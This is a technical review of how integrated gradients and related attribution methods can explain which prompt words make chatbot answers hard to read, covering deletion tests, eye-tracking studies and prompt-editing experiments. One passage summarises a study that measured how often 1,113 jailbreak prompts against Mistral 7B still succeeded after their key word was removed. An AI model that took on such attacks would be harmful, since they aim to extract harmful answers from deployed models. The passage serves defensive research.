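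It is also unclear what the scores measure. The 13 scores add up to 1.16. If the target were the probability of "complex", completeness would limit the total for all the tokens to 0.98. The printed list leaves out the comma and the full stop, so the full total could still be within that limit if the missing tokens together scored −0.18 or less. It seems more likely that the target was the classifier's raw output, which has no upper limit until it is converted to a probability, or that someone rescaled the scores. Rescaling is common. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), a user study of how people interpret highlighted words, showed participants normalised integrated gradients scores.

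Khallaf and colleagues don't state the target, the baseline or any scaling, so we can't interpret the +0.30 for "sustainable" as 30 percentage points of probability. Most kinds of rescaling would preserve the ranking of words within the sentence, but might not preserve comparisons between sentences. Those comparisons matter because they next labelled words as complex across many sentences, without giving the score a word needed to qualify.

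### How many words would the editors have removed anyway?

Integrated gradients flagged 1,303 words in the original sentences as complex. The editors had removed 877 of them (67.31%) from the Easy to Read versions. Khallaf and colleagues take this as evidence that the model predicts complex words well and that integrated gradients is useful for explaining it.

The number of other words the editors removed is missing. In the health texts, 183,677 words of standard English became 30,253 words of Easy to Read English. Even if every word of the short versions came from the originals, the editors dropped at least 83.5% of the running words. Words flagged at random in texts like these would have disappeared more than 67% of the time.

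The 1,303 words may instead come from a smaller set of 155 original sentences matched with their simplified versions. These shrank only from 4,166 words to 3,259, a net loss of about 22%. The share of original words removed must be higher, because editors also replace words and add explanations. Khallaf and colleagues don't specify which texts they compared, so the chance rate could lie anywhere in a wide range.

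Gârbacea and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a random baseline. They counted how many of the words highlighted in complex sentences were absent from the simplified versions, and did the same for words highlighted at random. Their texts were news articles that professional editors had simplified (Newsela), Wikipedia sentences (WikiLarge), and titles of scientific papers paired with titles of press releases (Biendata).

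| Texts | Average tokens, complex → simple | Smallest possible loss | Random highlights removed | Best method's highlights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela | 23.1 → 12.8 | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| WikiLarge | 25.1 → 18.6 | 26% | 41% | 88% |
| Biendata | 13.4 → 10.1 | 25% | 74% | 84% |

The chance rate was higher than the shortening alone would suggest, and for the scientific titles it was above the 67% in the Scottish study. Flagged words did slightly worse than chance if the Scottish editors rewrote as freely as the writers of the press releases, but much better than chance if they rewrote as lightly as the people who simplified the Wikipedia sentences.

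The best methods, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one text) and SHAP, also had mixed results. On the news articles, the better of the two beat random highlighting by only four percentage points. LIME produced the large gain on Wikipedia, but deleting the words it highlighted left sentences further from their simplified versions than deleting random words did, with an average edit distance of 25.1 compared with 17.0.

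A fair test of the Scottish result would first count how many unflagged words the editors removed from the same sentences. If all 1,303 flagged words came from the 155 matched sentences, those sentences also contained 2,863 unflagged words. If the editors removed 1,927 of these, the removal rate would be 67%, the same as for flagged words, and the flags would give no information about which words editors remove. If they removed 859, the rate would be 30%, and flagged words would be more than twice as likely to be removed.

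Even that gap could be misleading, because words like "and" and "to" get low scores and also tend to stay in the text, since almost any rewritten sentence needs them. A better comparison would use only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and shuffle the scores among these words within each sentence. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times would show how often chance alone produces 67%. Another useful comparison would flag the same number of words by a simple rule, such as choosing the longest or rarest. If that rule does equally well, integrated gradients adds nothing for an editor, although it may still describe the classifier correctly.

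Whether editors removed a word is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. "Care" was among the flagged words they removed most often, though it is short, common and hard to avoid in documents about care services. They probably cut it along with the phrases around it. They also cut the easy phrase "of course" from a sentence about being nervous. In another text they kept "co-design" and added a sentence explaining it. "Co-design" may have been the hardest word in that text, but the test would count flagging it as a false alarm.

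*Interpreting Readability Evaluation with Explainable AI*, a project plan by Khallaf, proposes comparing explanations with the specific changes that editors made, using texts that link original words to simplified ones. This would distinguish a word that an editor replaced from one that was deleted along with its paragraph. The plan also includes tests of whether the scores are faithful to the model, but it has no results yet.

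### Comparing scores with eye movements

Editors estimate what readers will find hard. Eye tracking measures difficulty more directly, because people tend to look longer at words that take more effort, skip easy ones, and reread when they get confused. No published study appears to have compared integrated gradients scores from a readability classifier with eye movements, but a few have done so for other kinds of text classifier.

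The closest study, *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (de Langis and Kang, 2022), examined politeness and sentiment. Twenty people read 90 short texts, averaging about 22 words, in blocks of ten. Before each block, the researchers told them which style to expect, such as politeness, but two of the ten texts had the opposite style. Readers should look longer at the words that reveal the unexpected style. The researchers compared these eye movements with words that three other people had highlighted as contributing to the style, and with integrated gradients scores from a BERT classifier.

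For each measure, the researchers marked a small group of words as important if its score was above the median. They calculated the overlap between two measures by dividing the number of groups marked as important under both by the number marked under at least one. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.31 between eye movements and either of the other two measures, and 0.05 to 0.06 for all three together.

This overlap is no more than chance would produce, though De Langis and Kang describe it as some agreement. If two measures each mark half of the groups at random, a quarter will have both marks and three-quarters at least one, so the expected overlap is 0.33. For three measures, it is one-eighth divided by seven-eighths, or 0.14. Ties among the human highlights may have left fewer than half marked, which would lower these values somewhat. But the correlations between the scores were also mostly near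 zero.

In *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024) found much stronger agreement using plain gradients. Their readers and models both judged the sentiment of film reviews. For BERT, the average rank correlation between gradient size and looking time was 0.61 after training on sentiment, 0.55 before that training, and 0.24 with random weights.

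A model with random weights contains no information about language, so something simpler must explain that 0.24, and word length is a likely explanation. Long words often consist of several tokens, and Wu and colleagues added up the gradients of a word's tokens, which gives long words higher scores. People also look longer at long words. In de Langis and Kang's statistical model of looking time, the t-value, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was 31.9 for length and 2.4 for the unexpected style. Comparisons between attributions and reading times therefore need to account for word length and frequency.

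Wu and colleagues suggest trying integrated gradients next. In *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information*, Ikhwantri (2024) compared integrated gradients with plain gradients, attention weights and a method that alters the input. For classifying sentiment and identifying relations between people or things, plain gradients on a Transformer, the design behind current language models, gave the scores closest to human eye movements. This doesn't show that plain gradients were more faithful to the model, because a model can classify a text correctly by using words that people barely look at, and a faithful method should then disagree with the readers. Ikhwantri found that the link between closer agreement with readers and better answers varied with the task, the model and the attribution method.

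Two other studies are closer to the subject but use attention weights instead of gradients. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) tracks people's eyes as they read chatbot responses and compares how long they look at each word with the model's attention to it. Wilkens, Watrin and François (2024), in *Paying attention to the words*, explain a classifier of French texts for foreign learners. They test whether it attends to words that people learn late or rarely see, but they don't compare its attention with that of actual readers.

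### Whether readability scores match reading at all

Even perfectly faithful word scores are of little use if the readability model's overall judgment is wrong. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgments with 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers. The participants read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, either in the original or as simplified by language teachers. On average, about 106 people read each version of each paragraph.

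Simplification sped up reading by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. The researchers then checked whether a readability method showed the largest drops in difficulty for the paragraphs where simplification helped readers most. The original and simplified versions covered the same content, so this comparison separated a text's style from its topic.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade, five other formulas, trained readability models and two commercial systems all did poorly, as did six language models asked to rate the texts, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Word length, word frequency and surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is, usually matched or beat these methods. Surprisal, computed with the tiny language model Pythia 70M, was the best predictor overall. This supports the idea that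 surprisal from a small model could measure difficulty better than Flesch-Kincaid.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues left out two-category classifiers like the one in the Scottish study, so the Scottish classifier might track reading ease better than the methods they tested. Researchers would have to measure this before using its word scores to decide what slows readers down. Surprisal also gives every word its own value, so finding the unexpected words in an answer doesn't require integrated gradients.

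### Reasons that don't belong to any one word

Reading speed is only part of what people mean by difficulty. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (*Readability Reconsidered*, 2025) studied the reasons people gave for judging 90 *ELI-Why* answers to be at elementary, high-school or graduate level, with 30 in each group. Two of the researchers sorted the reasons into five categories, and one answer could fall into several.

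| Reason | Elementary | High school | Graduate | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or terminology | 23 | 23 | 26 | 72 |
| Detail and depth | 9 | 14 | 14 | 37 |
| Sentence structure | 10 | 13 | 11 | 34 |
| Where the topic is taught | 3 | 13 | 12 | 28 |
| Examples or analogies | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

People mentioned wording for 80% of the answers, which is encouraging for word-level scores. However, the categories follow the instructions given to the original judges, so people may have mentioned wording partly because it was in those instructions. All the answers came from GPT-4, and people may judge other models' answers for different reasons.

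The other reasons are harder to attribute to particular words. If we start from an empty sentence and apply integrated gradients to the sentence-length part of the Flesch-Kincaid formula, each word gets 0.39 grades, whether it is "the" or "sustainable". These scores are correct, but a reader would not learn from them that the sentence should be split. A trained classifier might give more credit to commas and joining words. Khallaf and colleagues regard near-zero scores for "and" as a sign that the method works, but "and" can be what makes a sentence long.

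Counting removed words also misses sentence splits. The Scottish editors split one sentence, about a man who takes part in community activities with help from his assistants and family, into two. They changed some of the words, but the split itself removed no word that a flag could match.

A missing example or analogy has no tokens, so integrated gradients can't give it a score. To find out whether one would have made an answer easier, we have to add it and rate the answer again. Depth depends on many tokens together. If an answer explains three steps of a chemical reaction where one would do, no single token is responsible for the extra detail. Adding up the token scores in each sentence might reveal the unnecessary steps, provided the classifier responds to depth.

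A readability classifier's score may partly reflect the level at which schools teach a topic. A term like "endergonicity" may get a high difficulty score because it is associated with university chemistry. Replacing it with plainer words might lower the score without making the idea easier to understand.

The choice of human data for checking a classifier also matters. Belem and colleagues compared more than 20 readability measures with people's judgments of difficulty on five datasets, and language models acting as judges performed best. In the eye-tracking study, language models predicted reading ease poorly. The texts and models differed, but the results probably also reflect a real difference between what people call difficult and what slows their reading. A classifier's word scores could therefore match people's judgments but not their reading speed, or the reverse.

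Asking people whether highlighted words look right can be unreliable. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that highlighting nearby words changes how important people think a word is. Earlier studies found that the word's length also affects their judgment. Having people mark the difficult words before they see any scores would be safer.

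### From the answer back to the prompt

Suppose a chatbot's answer includes the sentence about financially sustainable care. If the classifier had passed the checks above, its word scores could help us choose which words to replace first. We couldn't use them to learn how the prompt affected the answer, because the classifier never receives the prompt. "Explain care funding" and "explain care funding to a policy adviser" could lead to the same answer, and each word in it would get the same score both times, even if the word "adviser" had made that answer ten times as likely.

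"Sustainable" might be in the answer because the user wrote it, because "adviser" led the model to write formally, or because the model writes that way by default. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the language model that produced the answer. We could then use the classifier's rating as the grade in the average-grade target.

That calculation uses only the classifier's rating of each whole answer, not its word scores. A classifier with strange word scores could therefore be a good target, as long as its ratings matched how hard people find the answers.

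## Deletion tests of integrated gradients on generative models

Researchers test attributions by deleting the highest-scoring words from the prompt and measuring how much the model's output changes. If the scores are right, deleting those words should change the output more than deleting others. Researchers use this indirect test because nobody knows for certain which words of a real prompt made a chatbot's answer hard to read, so they can't check the attributions against a correct answer.

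### How the tests work

Suppose "force" has a probability of 0.60 of being the next word in an answer, and an attribution method picks two prompt words as the most important. If we delete those two words, the probability falls to 0.15. If we keep only those two and delete everything else, it is 0.50. This gives two scores:

- Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting the top words, 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. A larger drop is better.
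- Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except the top words, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. A smaller drop is better.

Both tests assume that the model processes a prompt with missing words much as it processes a normal one. But deleting words can change the response simply because the remaining text is unusual, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues preferred axioms to deletion tests.

We also have to decide how many words count as "top". Soft versions of the tests avoid this by using every score. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and treat each one as the probability of keeping that word's embedding. They replace the embeddings that aren't kept with zeros. Soft comprehensiveness instead uses one minus each rescaled score as the probability of keeping the embedding, so high-scoring words are the most likely to be removed.

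The soft tests then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They divide this by the distance that results from replacing the whole prompt with zeros. Suppose that zeroing the whole prompt moves the probabilities by 0.5, removing mostly high-scoring words moves them by 0.4, and keeping mostly high-scoring words moves them by 0.2. Then

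soft comprehensiveness = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

soft sufficiency = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6

Higher is now better for both. Researchers designed the soft tests partly to avoid unnatural inputs, but I doubt they succeed, because each random draw still leaves every embedding either intact or all zeros. The tests also can't use negative scores, so they can't check whether a method distinguishes words that made an answer harder from words that made it easier.

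### Integrated gradients against other methods

Huang and Chan (2026) made the most careful comparison on decoder-only models, the left-to-right design behind most chatbots, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They first found a flaw in the soft tests. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores beat integrated gradients on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089, because they let the model see more of the text. The random scores kept about 80 tokens of each review on average, while integrated gradients kept 18.

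To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 lowers their average from 0.75 to about 0.58 without changing their order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results into one number.

The tests used five datasets. Three involve classification: two collections of film reviews, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the other two, the model writes freely, either answering "why" questions about stories (TellMeWhy) or continuing Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio). The table averages the results over all five datasets, and the columns for small models also average over Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

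| Method | Sufficiency, small models | Comprehensiveness, small models | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B | Seconds per review, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 6.45 |
| Input times gradient | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Attention weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
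| Value zeroing | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 45.20 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Random scores | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.38 | – |

Value zeroing is a form of occlusion, which hides one token at a time and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines how strongly the model attends to a token with how much the information from that token raises the next word's score.

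Integrated gradients clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, but so did every other method, and input times gradient did about as well in a tenth of the time. On one of the small models, integrated gradients only matched random scores on comprehensiveness, at 0.499. On Llama 70B it came last on comprehensiveness, with 0.366 against 0.377 for random scores, and it also scored below random on both free-writing datasets, which are the closest to a chatbot's answers.

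The exact order may not be reliable. Huang and Chan ran integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. They also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM used separately for each model and dataset, picking the number that did best on these same tests. On one of the small models, the comprehensiveness scores for BoolQ were large enough to dominate the average. If we leave BoolQ out for that model, Grad-ELLM falls from first to fourth out of nine, attention weights rise from seventh to second, and integrated gradients drops from fifth to seventh.

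Grad-ELLM has another drawback for readability, because it sets negative contributions to zero. It could not show that "child" lowered a grade.

*Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, reports that integrated gradients lost by a much larger margin to the paper's own method, HEAT (also called HETA). HEAT combines three measurements for each token: how information flows from it through the attention layers, how curved the model's output is around it, and how much the next-word probabilities change when it is masked. On GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, HEAT scored 9.2 for soft comprehensiveness on TellMeWhy and 3.8 on WikiBio, compared with 1.54 and 1.38 for integrated gradients.

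I put little weight on the size of this gap. The tests are the original soft ones, so some of HEAT's lead could come from removing more text. One attention-based method also scored exactly −1.48 on all three datasets with Llama 70B. Comprehensiveness as Huang and Chan define it can't be negative, and identical results on such different texts suggest an error.

Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 paragraphs that each join a passage from a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by subtracting the weight it gives to the story from the weight it gives to the relevant science words. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so it gave more weight to the irrelevant story. The story always came first, so this fits Liu and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients with a zero baseline can favour early tokens. HEAT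 scored between 4.25 and 5.10, which is hard to explain because its weights are never negative and should add up to 1, so its score should not exceed 1.

They argue that integrated gradients also fails in principle when the whole path lies in a flat region. Their example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with both inputs going from −1 to 0. The output is 0 along the whole path, so both inputs score zero, although raising them further would eventually change the output. But zero is the correct score if the question is what changed the output from its baseline value. The example shows only that the method can miss the separate question of what would happen if the inputs went past their values in the real prompt.

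Neither study tested a Shapley-type method, so they can't settle how integrated gradients compares with those on decoder-only models.

### Why the rankings change with the test

One reason sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree is that prompt words can be redundant. If either "simply" or "child" is enough to make an answer simple, a method that highlights only "simply" scores well on sufficiency, because keeping that word alone preserves the effect. It scores badly on comprehensiveness, because "child" still makes the answer simple after "simply" is deleted. If both words are needed, the method scores well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, because deleting "simply" removes the effect but keeping it alone doesn't preserve it.

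Different methods can also do well on different tests, because deleting a few top words tests only whether a method puts the right words first, while the soft tests use the whole list. Huang and Chan ran an ordinary deletion test on the classification datasets, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model changed its answer. With Llama 8B, value zeroing now did best, at 0.286, followed by a version of Grad-ELLM at 0.284 and attention weights at 0.276. Integrated gradients got 0.245, and random scores got 0.231. On the longer film reviews, integrated gradients did slightly worse than random.

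Finally, a model can compensate for deleted words. When a word is removed, the attention layers recalculate their weights and may draw the same information from elsewhere. Huang and Chan prevented this by repeating their soft tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values. On one of the small models, Grad-ELLM had led in comprehensiveness but now scored below integrated gradients, at 0.500 against 0.511.

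Letting the model readjust seems more relevant for studying readability, because the model also readjusts when a user edits a prompt. Freezing attention is more useful for finding out which prompt words the model used to produce its original response.

### A method can pass the test and miss the difficulty

All of these tests measure the probabilities of words, usually those in an answer the model has already written. They don't measure whether a new answer would be easier to read.

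In the invented model with a topic word and an audience word, the audience word "physicist" raises the average grade by 3.05, while the topic word "sky" affects only which of two equally hard wordings the model uses. One of those wordings has a probability of 0.84. Deleting "physicist" lowers this to 0.48, and deleting "sky" lowers it to 0.44. A comprehensiveness test that deletes one word would therefore give a higher score to a method that picks "sky" than to one that correctly picks "physicist" as the cause of the difficulty.

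Real prompts probably behave the same way. A high score in these tests is evidence that a method finds words that affect an answer's text, but the method could still be poor at finding words that affect the answer's difficulty.

A better test would delete words from the prompt and grade the new answers. It could also check the signs of the scores, since deleting the words with the highest positive scores should lower the average grade and deleting those with the most negative scores should raise it.

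### Attributing a property of the whole response

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, ran a signed test of this kind, though not for readability. They used integrated gradients to score prompt tokens by their contribution to the log-probability of a good answer minus that of a bad one, such as a true answer and a false one. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores increased the models' preference for the good answer, and removing those with the most positive scores decreased it. The test measured the same quantity as the attribution, so it directly checked whether the scores identified the tokens that raised or lowered that preference.

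They then used the scores to steer models, which means changing how a model behaves by editing its internal activations while it writes. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the three tokens with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.
2. Replace each group with baseline tokens and record how the model's activations change.
3. Find the main direction of these changes across 50 examples.
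4. Push the activations in the desired direction while the model answers new questions.

Nguyen and colleagues compared attribution methods by changing how step 1 chose the tokens and measuring the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text. Average accuracy was 59.8% with integrated gradients, 58.2% with SmoothGrad (which averages plain gradients over several noisy copies of the input), 55.4% with plain gradients and 52.8% with random tokens. They conclude that integrated gradients is the most reliable choice.

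This is the best evidence here for integrated gradients, but it is narrow. SmoothGrad was slightly better on one of the three datasets, and the comparison did not include input times gradient, attention weights or occlusion. Step 3 combines 50 prompts, so better steering is only indirect evidence that the scores were right for any particular prompt.

The target used by Nguyen and colleagues also suits readability, because it has the same form as the contrast between a hard answer and a plainer one. When they used the log-probability of a single answer instead, accuracy on the truthfulness questions was about two points lower for Llama and three points lower for Qwen, which suggests that the contrastive target selects more relevant tokens.

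Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, come closer to asking which prompt words gave a response a certain property. They gave seven models prompts designed to bring out toxic language and scored the responses with Perspective, an online service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They kept the prompts whose responses scored at least 0.8 and applied Captum's layered integrated gradients, which computes attributions at a chosen layer of the model. They then clustered the tokens into a high-attribution and a low-attribution group. Nouns were the largest category in the high-attribution group, at about 25% of the prompt tokens, followed by verbs at 14%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nouns are the main lexical trigger of toxic output.

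The results don't support that conclusion, because nouns are common in almost any English text. We would need to know how many of the low-scoring tokens were also nouns. The study also included only toxic responses, so it can't show that the same nouns are rarer in prompts with harmless responses.

It is also unclear what the attributions explain, because the paper doesn't specify the target or the baseline. The target can't easily have been the Perspective score, since Perspective is an online service that doesn't provide gradients. It was more likely the probability of the response's text, which is Captum's default. In that case, the scores show which prompt words made that text likely, not which words made it toxic. This reading fits one example, a prompt consisting of an obscene insult, where the high-scoring group contained "go", "a" and "you entitled" and the low-scoring group contained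 the two obscene words.

Someone could easily make the same mistake with readability. They might collect answers that score above grade 14, attribute the answers' log-probabilities to the prompt words, and conclude that the words with the highest attributions made the answers hard to read.

### Replacing words and scoring the new response

Changing the prompt and scoring the model's new response needs no gradients and works with any measure of difficulty, but it can require generating a very large number of responses.

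MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of pieces to test by working from large pieces of text to small ones. Suppose a prompt has 20 sentences of 15 words each. MExGen can first score the 20 sentences, then score the 15 words in the most important one. It then has 35 pieces to test instead of 300.

To score the pieces, it can use any of three methods:

- Leave-one-out removes one piece at a time.
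- L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing combinations of neighbouring pieces.
- C-LIME removes a few pieces at random, repeats this many times, and fits a linear model that predicts the effect of each piece.

The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pieces, not exponentially as with exact Shapley values. C-LIME might use ten runs per piece.

If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen can measure the change in the original answer's log-probability. Otherwise, it compares the new text with the original, for example with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested it on summaries and question answering by removing up to 20% of the tokens, starting with those it ranked highest. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the default Shapley-type method for text in a popular library, in all five combinations of model and dataset.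 The margin ranged from 4.0 (14.7 against 10.7) for a small summarisation model to 1.0 (31.7 against 30.7) for a much larger one. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five.

These were encoder-decoder models, which read the input with one network and write the output with another, so the ranking may differ for chatbots. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen's L-SHAP version to the chat models Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with the probability of the answer as the target.

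Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners, who thought the scores based on BERTScore were more faithful than those based on log-probability. The automated tests had not shown this advantage. The practitioners couldn't see how the model worked, so they may have been judging which scores looked convincing.

To use MExGen for readability, we would replace the similarity measure with the reading grade of the new response. For a 20-word prompt and 100 answers per version, leave-one-out would need 21 versions and 2,100 answers, while C-LIME with ten runs per word would need about 20,000 answers. Integrated gradients on the average grade with 50 steps needs 5,000 answers and 5,000 backward passes, so it doesn't necessarily take less compute than deleting words.

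### Aiming at one aspect of the response

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduced ConceptX, a method that can score prompt words by their effect on one aspect of a response. It scores only content words, such as nouns and verbs. It removes different combinations of them, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms, and the model answers each new prompt. ConceptX then measures how similar each response is to a target, which can be the original response, a reference text or a word such as "harmful". A word's score is the average difference in similarity between responses to prompts with and without it.

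Replacing words keeps the prompt grammatical, which should make the responses more realistic. The disadvantage is that the test then depends on a judgment about which words are neutral, made here by GPT-4o mini.

Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 240 instructions that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and tended to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of the cases for all three models tested. TokenSHAP, a Shapley-type method that removes individual tokens, did so in fewer than 10%. ConceptX ranked the gender word first almost twice as often when the target was the aspect "woman" or "man" as when it was the original response. This test is a little circular, though, because a prompt that contains "woman" probably leads to responses that mention women, and those are similar to the word "woman" whether or not they are stereotyped.

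Targeting a specific aspect of the response didn't help in a more practical test. Amara and colleagues took 1,113 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and removed the highest-scoring word from each prompt before giving the prompt to Mistral 7B.

| How the word was chosen | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No word removed | 46.3% |
| At random | 38.3% |
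| TokenSHAP | 31.2% |
| ConceptX, aimed at "harmful" | 31.5% |
| ConceptX, aimed at the original response | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to name the word | 23.3% |

Similarity to the word "harmful" may be a poor measure of harm, since a harmful answer needn't resemble that word. For the same reason, we should look for the causes of an easy answer by giving each response a reading grade rather than measuring its similarity to "simple".

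GPT-4o mini did slightly better than ConceptX just by naming a word, so asking a language model may also be an easy way to find candidates for a readability test. We could check each candidate by deleting the word and grading new answers, without having to trust the model's explanation.

Another test in the paper, on the sentiment of film reviews, seems less relevant. After removing the highest-scoring word, the researchers classified the edited review rather than the model's response to it. This shows whether the word carried sentiment in the review, but not how it affected the model.

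ConceptX also ignores words like "not", so it would miss half of what affects readability in "this is not for a child". Scoring only content words halves the computation, but Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of words.

### Learning from past deletions

AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does most of the deletions in advance. A language model has many attention heads, each of which decides in its own way which earlier tokens to use. Some heads are much better guides to a token's influence than others, so a simple average of their weights can be misleading. AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores a piece of the prompt as

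score = Σ θ × (the head's attention to that piece, averaged over the answer)

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random pieces of many prompts and measure how the probability of each answer changes. They choose the coefficients that best predict those changes. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has only 1,024 coefficients. Once these are learned, scoring a new prompt takes almost no extra work, because the model computes its attention weights anyway.

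The AT2 paper tests the scores in two ways. The first measures how much the answer's log-probability drops after deleting the top-scoring pieces. The second deletes many random sets of pieces and checks whether the sum of each set's scores predicts how the sets rank by effect. The paper reports that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that run many deletions for every answer, and several times faster. In a further experiment, using AT2 to remove unimportant parts of the background text from questions improved the models' answers.

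We could train the coefficients on changes in reading grade instead, but this might not work. In an answer that opens with "Technically", later words may attend to that opening rather than to "physicist" in the prompt. AT2 would then miss part of the prompt's influence, as the expected-difficulty target does.

### Words that matter only together

Deleting words one at a time can miss the most important ones. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". If we delete "doctor", the model can infer from "patient" that the story involves a doctor, and vice versa. Neither word therefore seems important when deleted alone, and according to the paper, this kind of test would rank "his" highest.

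Their method, now called JoPA, looks for a group of k words that matter when masked together:

1. Calculate one gradient for every token and mask the k tokens with the largest gradients.
2. Swap a masked token with an unmasked one, choosing at random but favouring tokens with large gradients.
3. Keep the swap if it lowers the probability of the original answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

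The method needs only one backward pass and far fewer runs than trying every combination. Chang and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients and Captum's one-token deletion on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and report that it performed strongly on summaries, questions and general instructions.

The search could still miss a pair of words when either one is enough to produce the effect. Suppose k is 2 and the current group contains neither "simply" nor "child". Masking only one of them has no effect, so nothing indicates that the search is getting closer. The starting gradients may not help either, because both can be near zero when the words are redundant. A longer search, or a few starting groups suggested by a person, would reduce this risk.

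For readability, we could search for the group that changes the average grade most, but the largest measured change may be due to chance. A 20-word prompt has 190 pairs, and an average of 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.15 grades. Even if no pair had any effect, the largest rise among the 190 would typically be about 0.4 grades. We should therefore generate new answers for the pair with the largest change and measure its effect again.

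## Experiments that change the prompt and measure the answer

We can measure what one part of a prompt does without an attribution method by changing that part, generating new answers and grading them. Several groups of researchers have done this with the audience named in a prompt. None of them computed integrated gradients, but they measured effects that a good attribution should reproduce. For example, suppose the answers get five grades harder when we change a patient's education in the prompt. If we use the original prompt as the baseline, the scores of the words that state the education should add up to about +5.

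### Naming an audience

For *ELI-Why*, Joshi and colleagues asked four models to answer each question for someone with an elementary, high-school or graduate education, and once more without specifying an audience. The Flesch Reading Ease scores of GPT-4's answers for the three audiences often overlapped, and many answers for each audience scored between high-school and college level. The audience affected the answers, but a single answer's score was a poor guide to its intended audience.

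Length differed more clearly. GPT-4 averaged 4.6 sentences for the elementary audience, 7.1 for high school, 8.5 for graduates, and 5.1 when the prompt named no audience. Measured against the prompt with no audience, the elementary description shortens the answer by only about half a sentence, while the graduate description lengthens it by more than three. If the graduate prompt were the baseline, the elementary description would look far more important, because the answer would shrink by almost four sentences.

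The researchers also asked people which level of education GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions suited. Three people judged each answer without knowing its intended audience. The majority picked the intended level about half the time, compared with the third expected from guessing, and placed most answers at high-school level.

Explanations that the researchers collected from websites for 40 questions did better, matching the intended level 79% of the time. This comparison favours the collected explanations, because the researchers took elementary ones from a forum for simple answers and graduate ones from research papers. They also told the models not to add ornamental words, after GPT-4 kept mentioning things like playing in the park to the elementary audience. That instruction may have removed some of the simplification.

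Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested whether models from 2025 could write answers for readers with different levels of expertise. For each of 98 scientific questions, a model wrote five versions of an answer, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Panigrahi and August measured jargon as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and checked whether it rose from each version to the next. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, increased the jargon at all four steps for 46% of the questions.

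Five values in random order would be fully ascending only once in 120 times. Claude got the individual steps right between 77% and 99% of the time. Most models did best on the step from college student to junior PhD student and worse on the later ones. When the audiences were further apart, from a child to an expert, Claude got the full order right 80% of the time, up from 46%.

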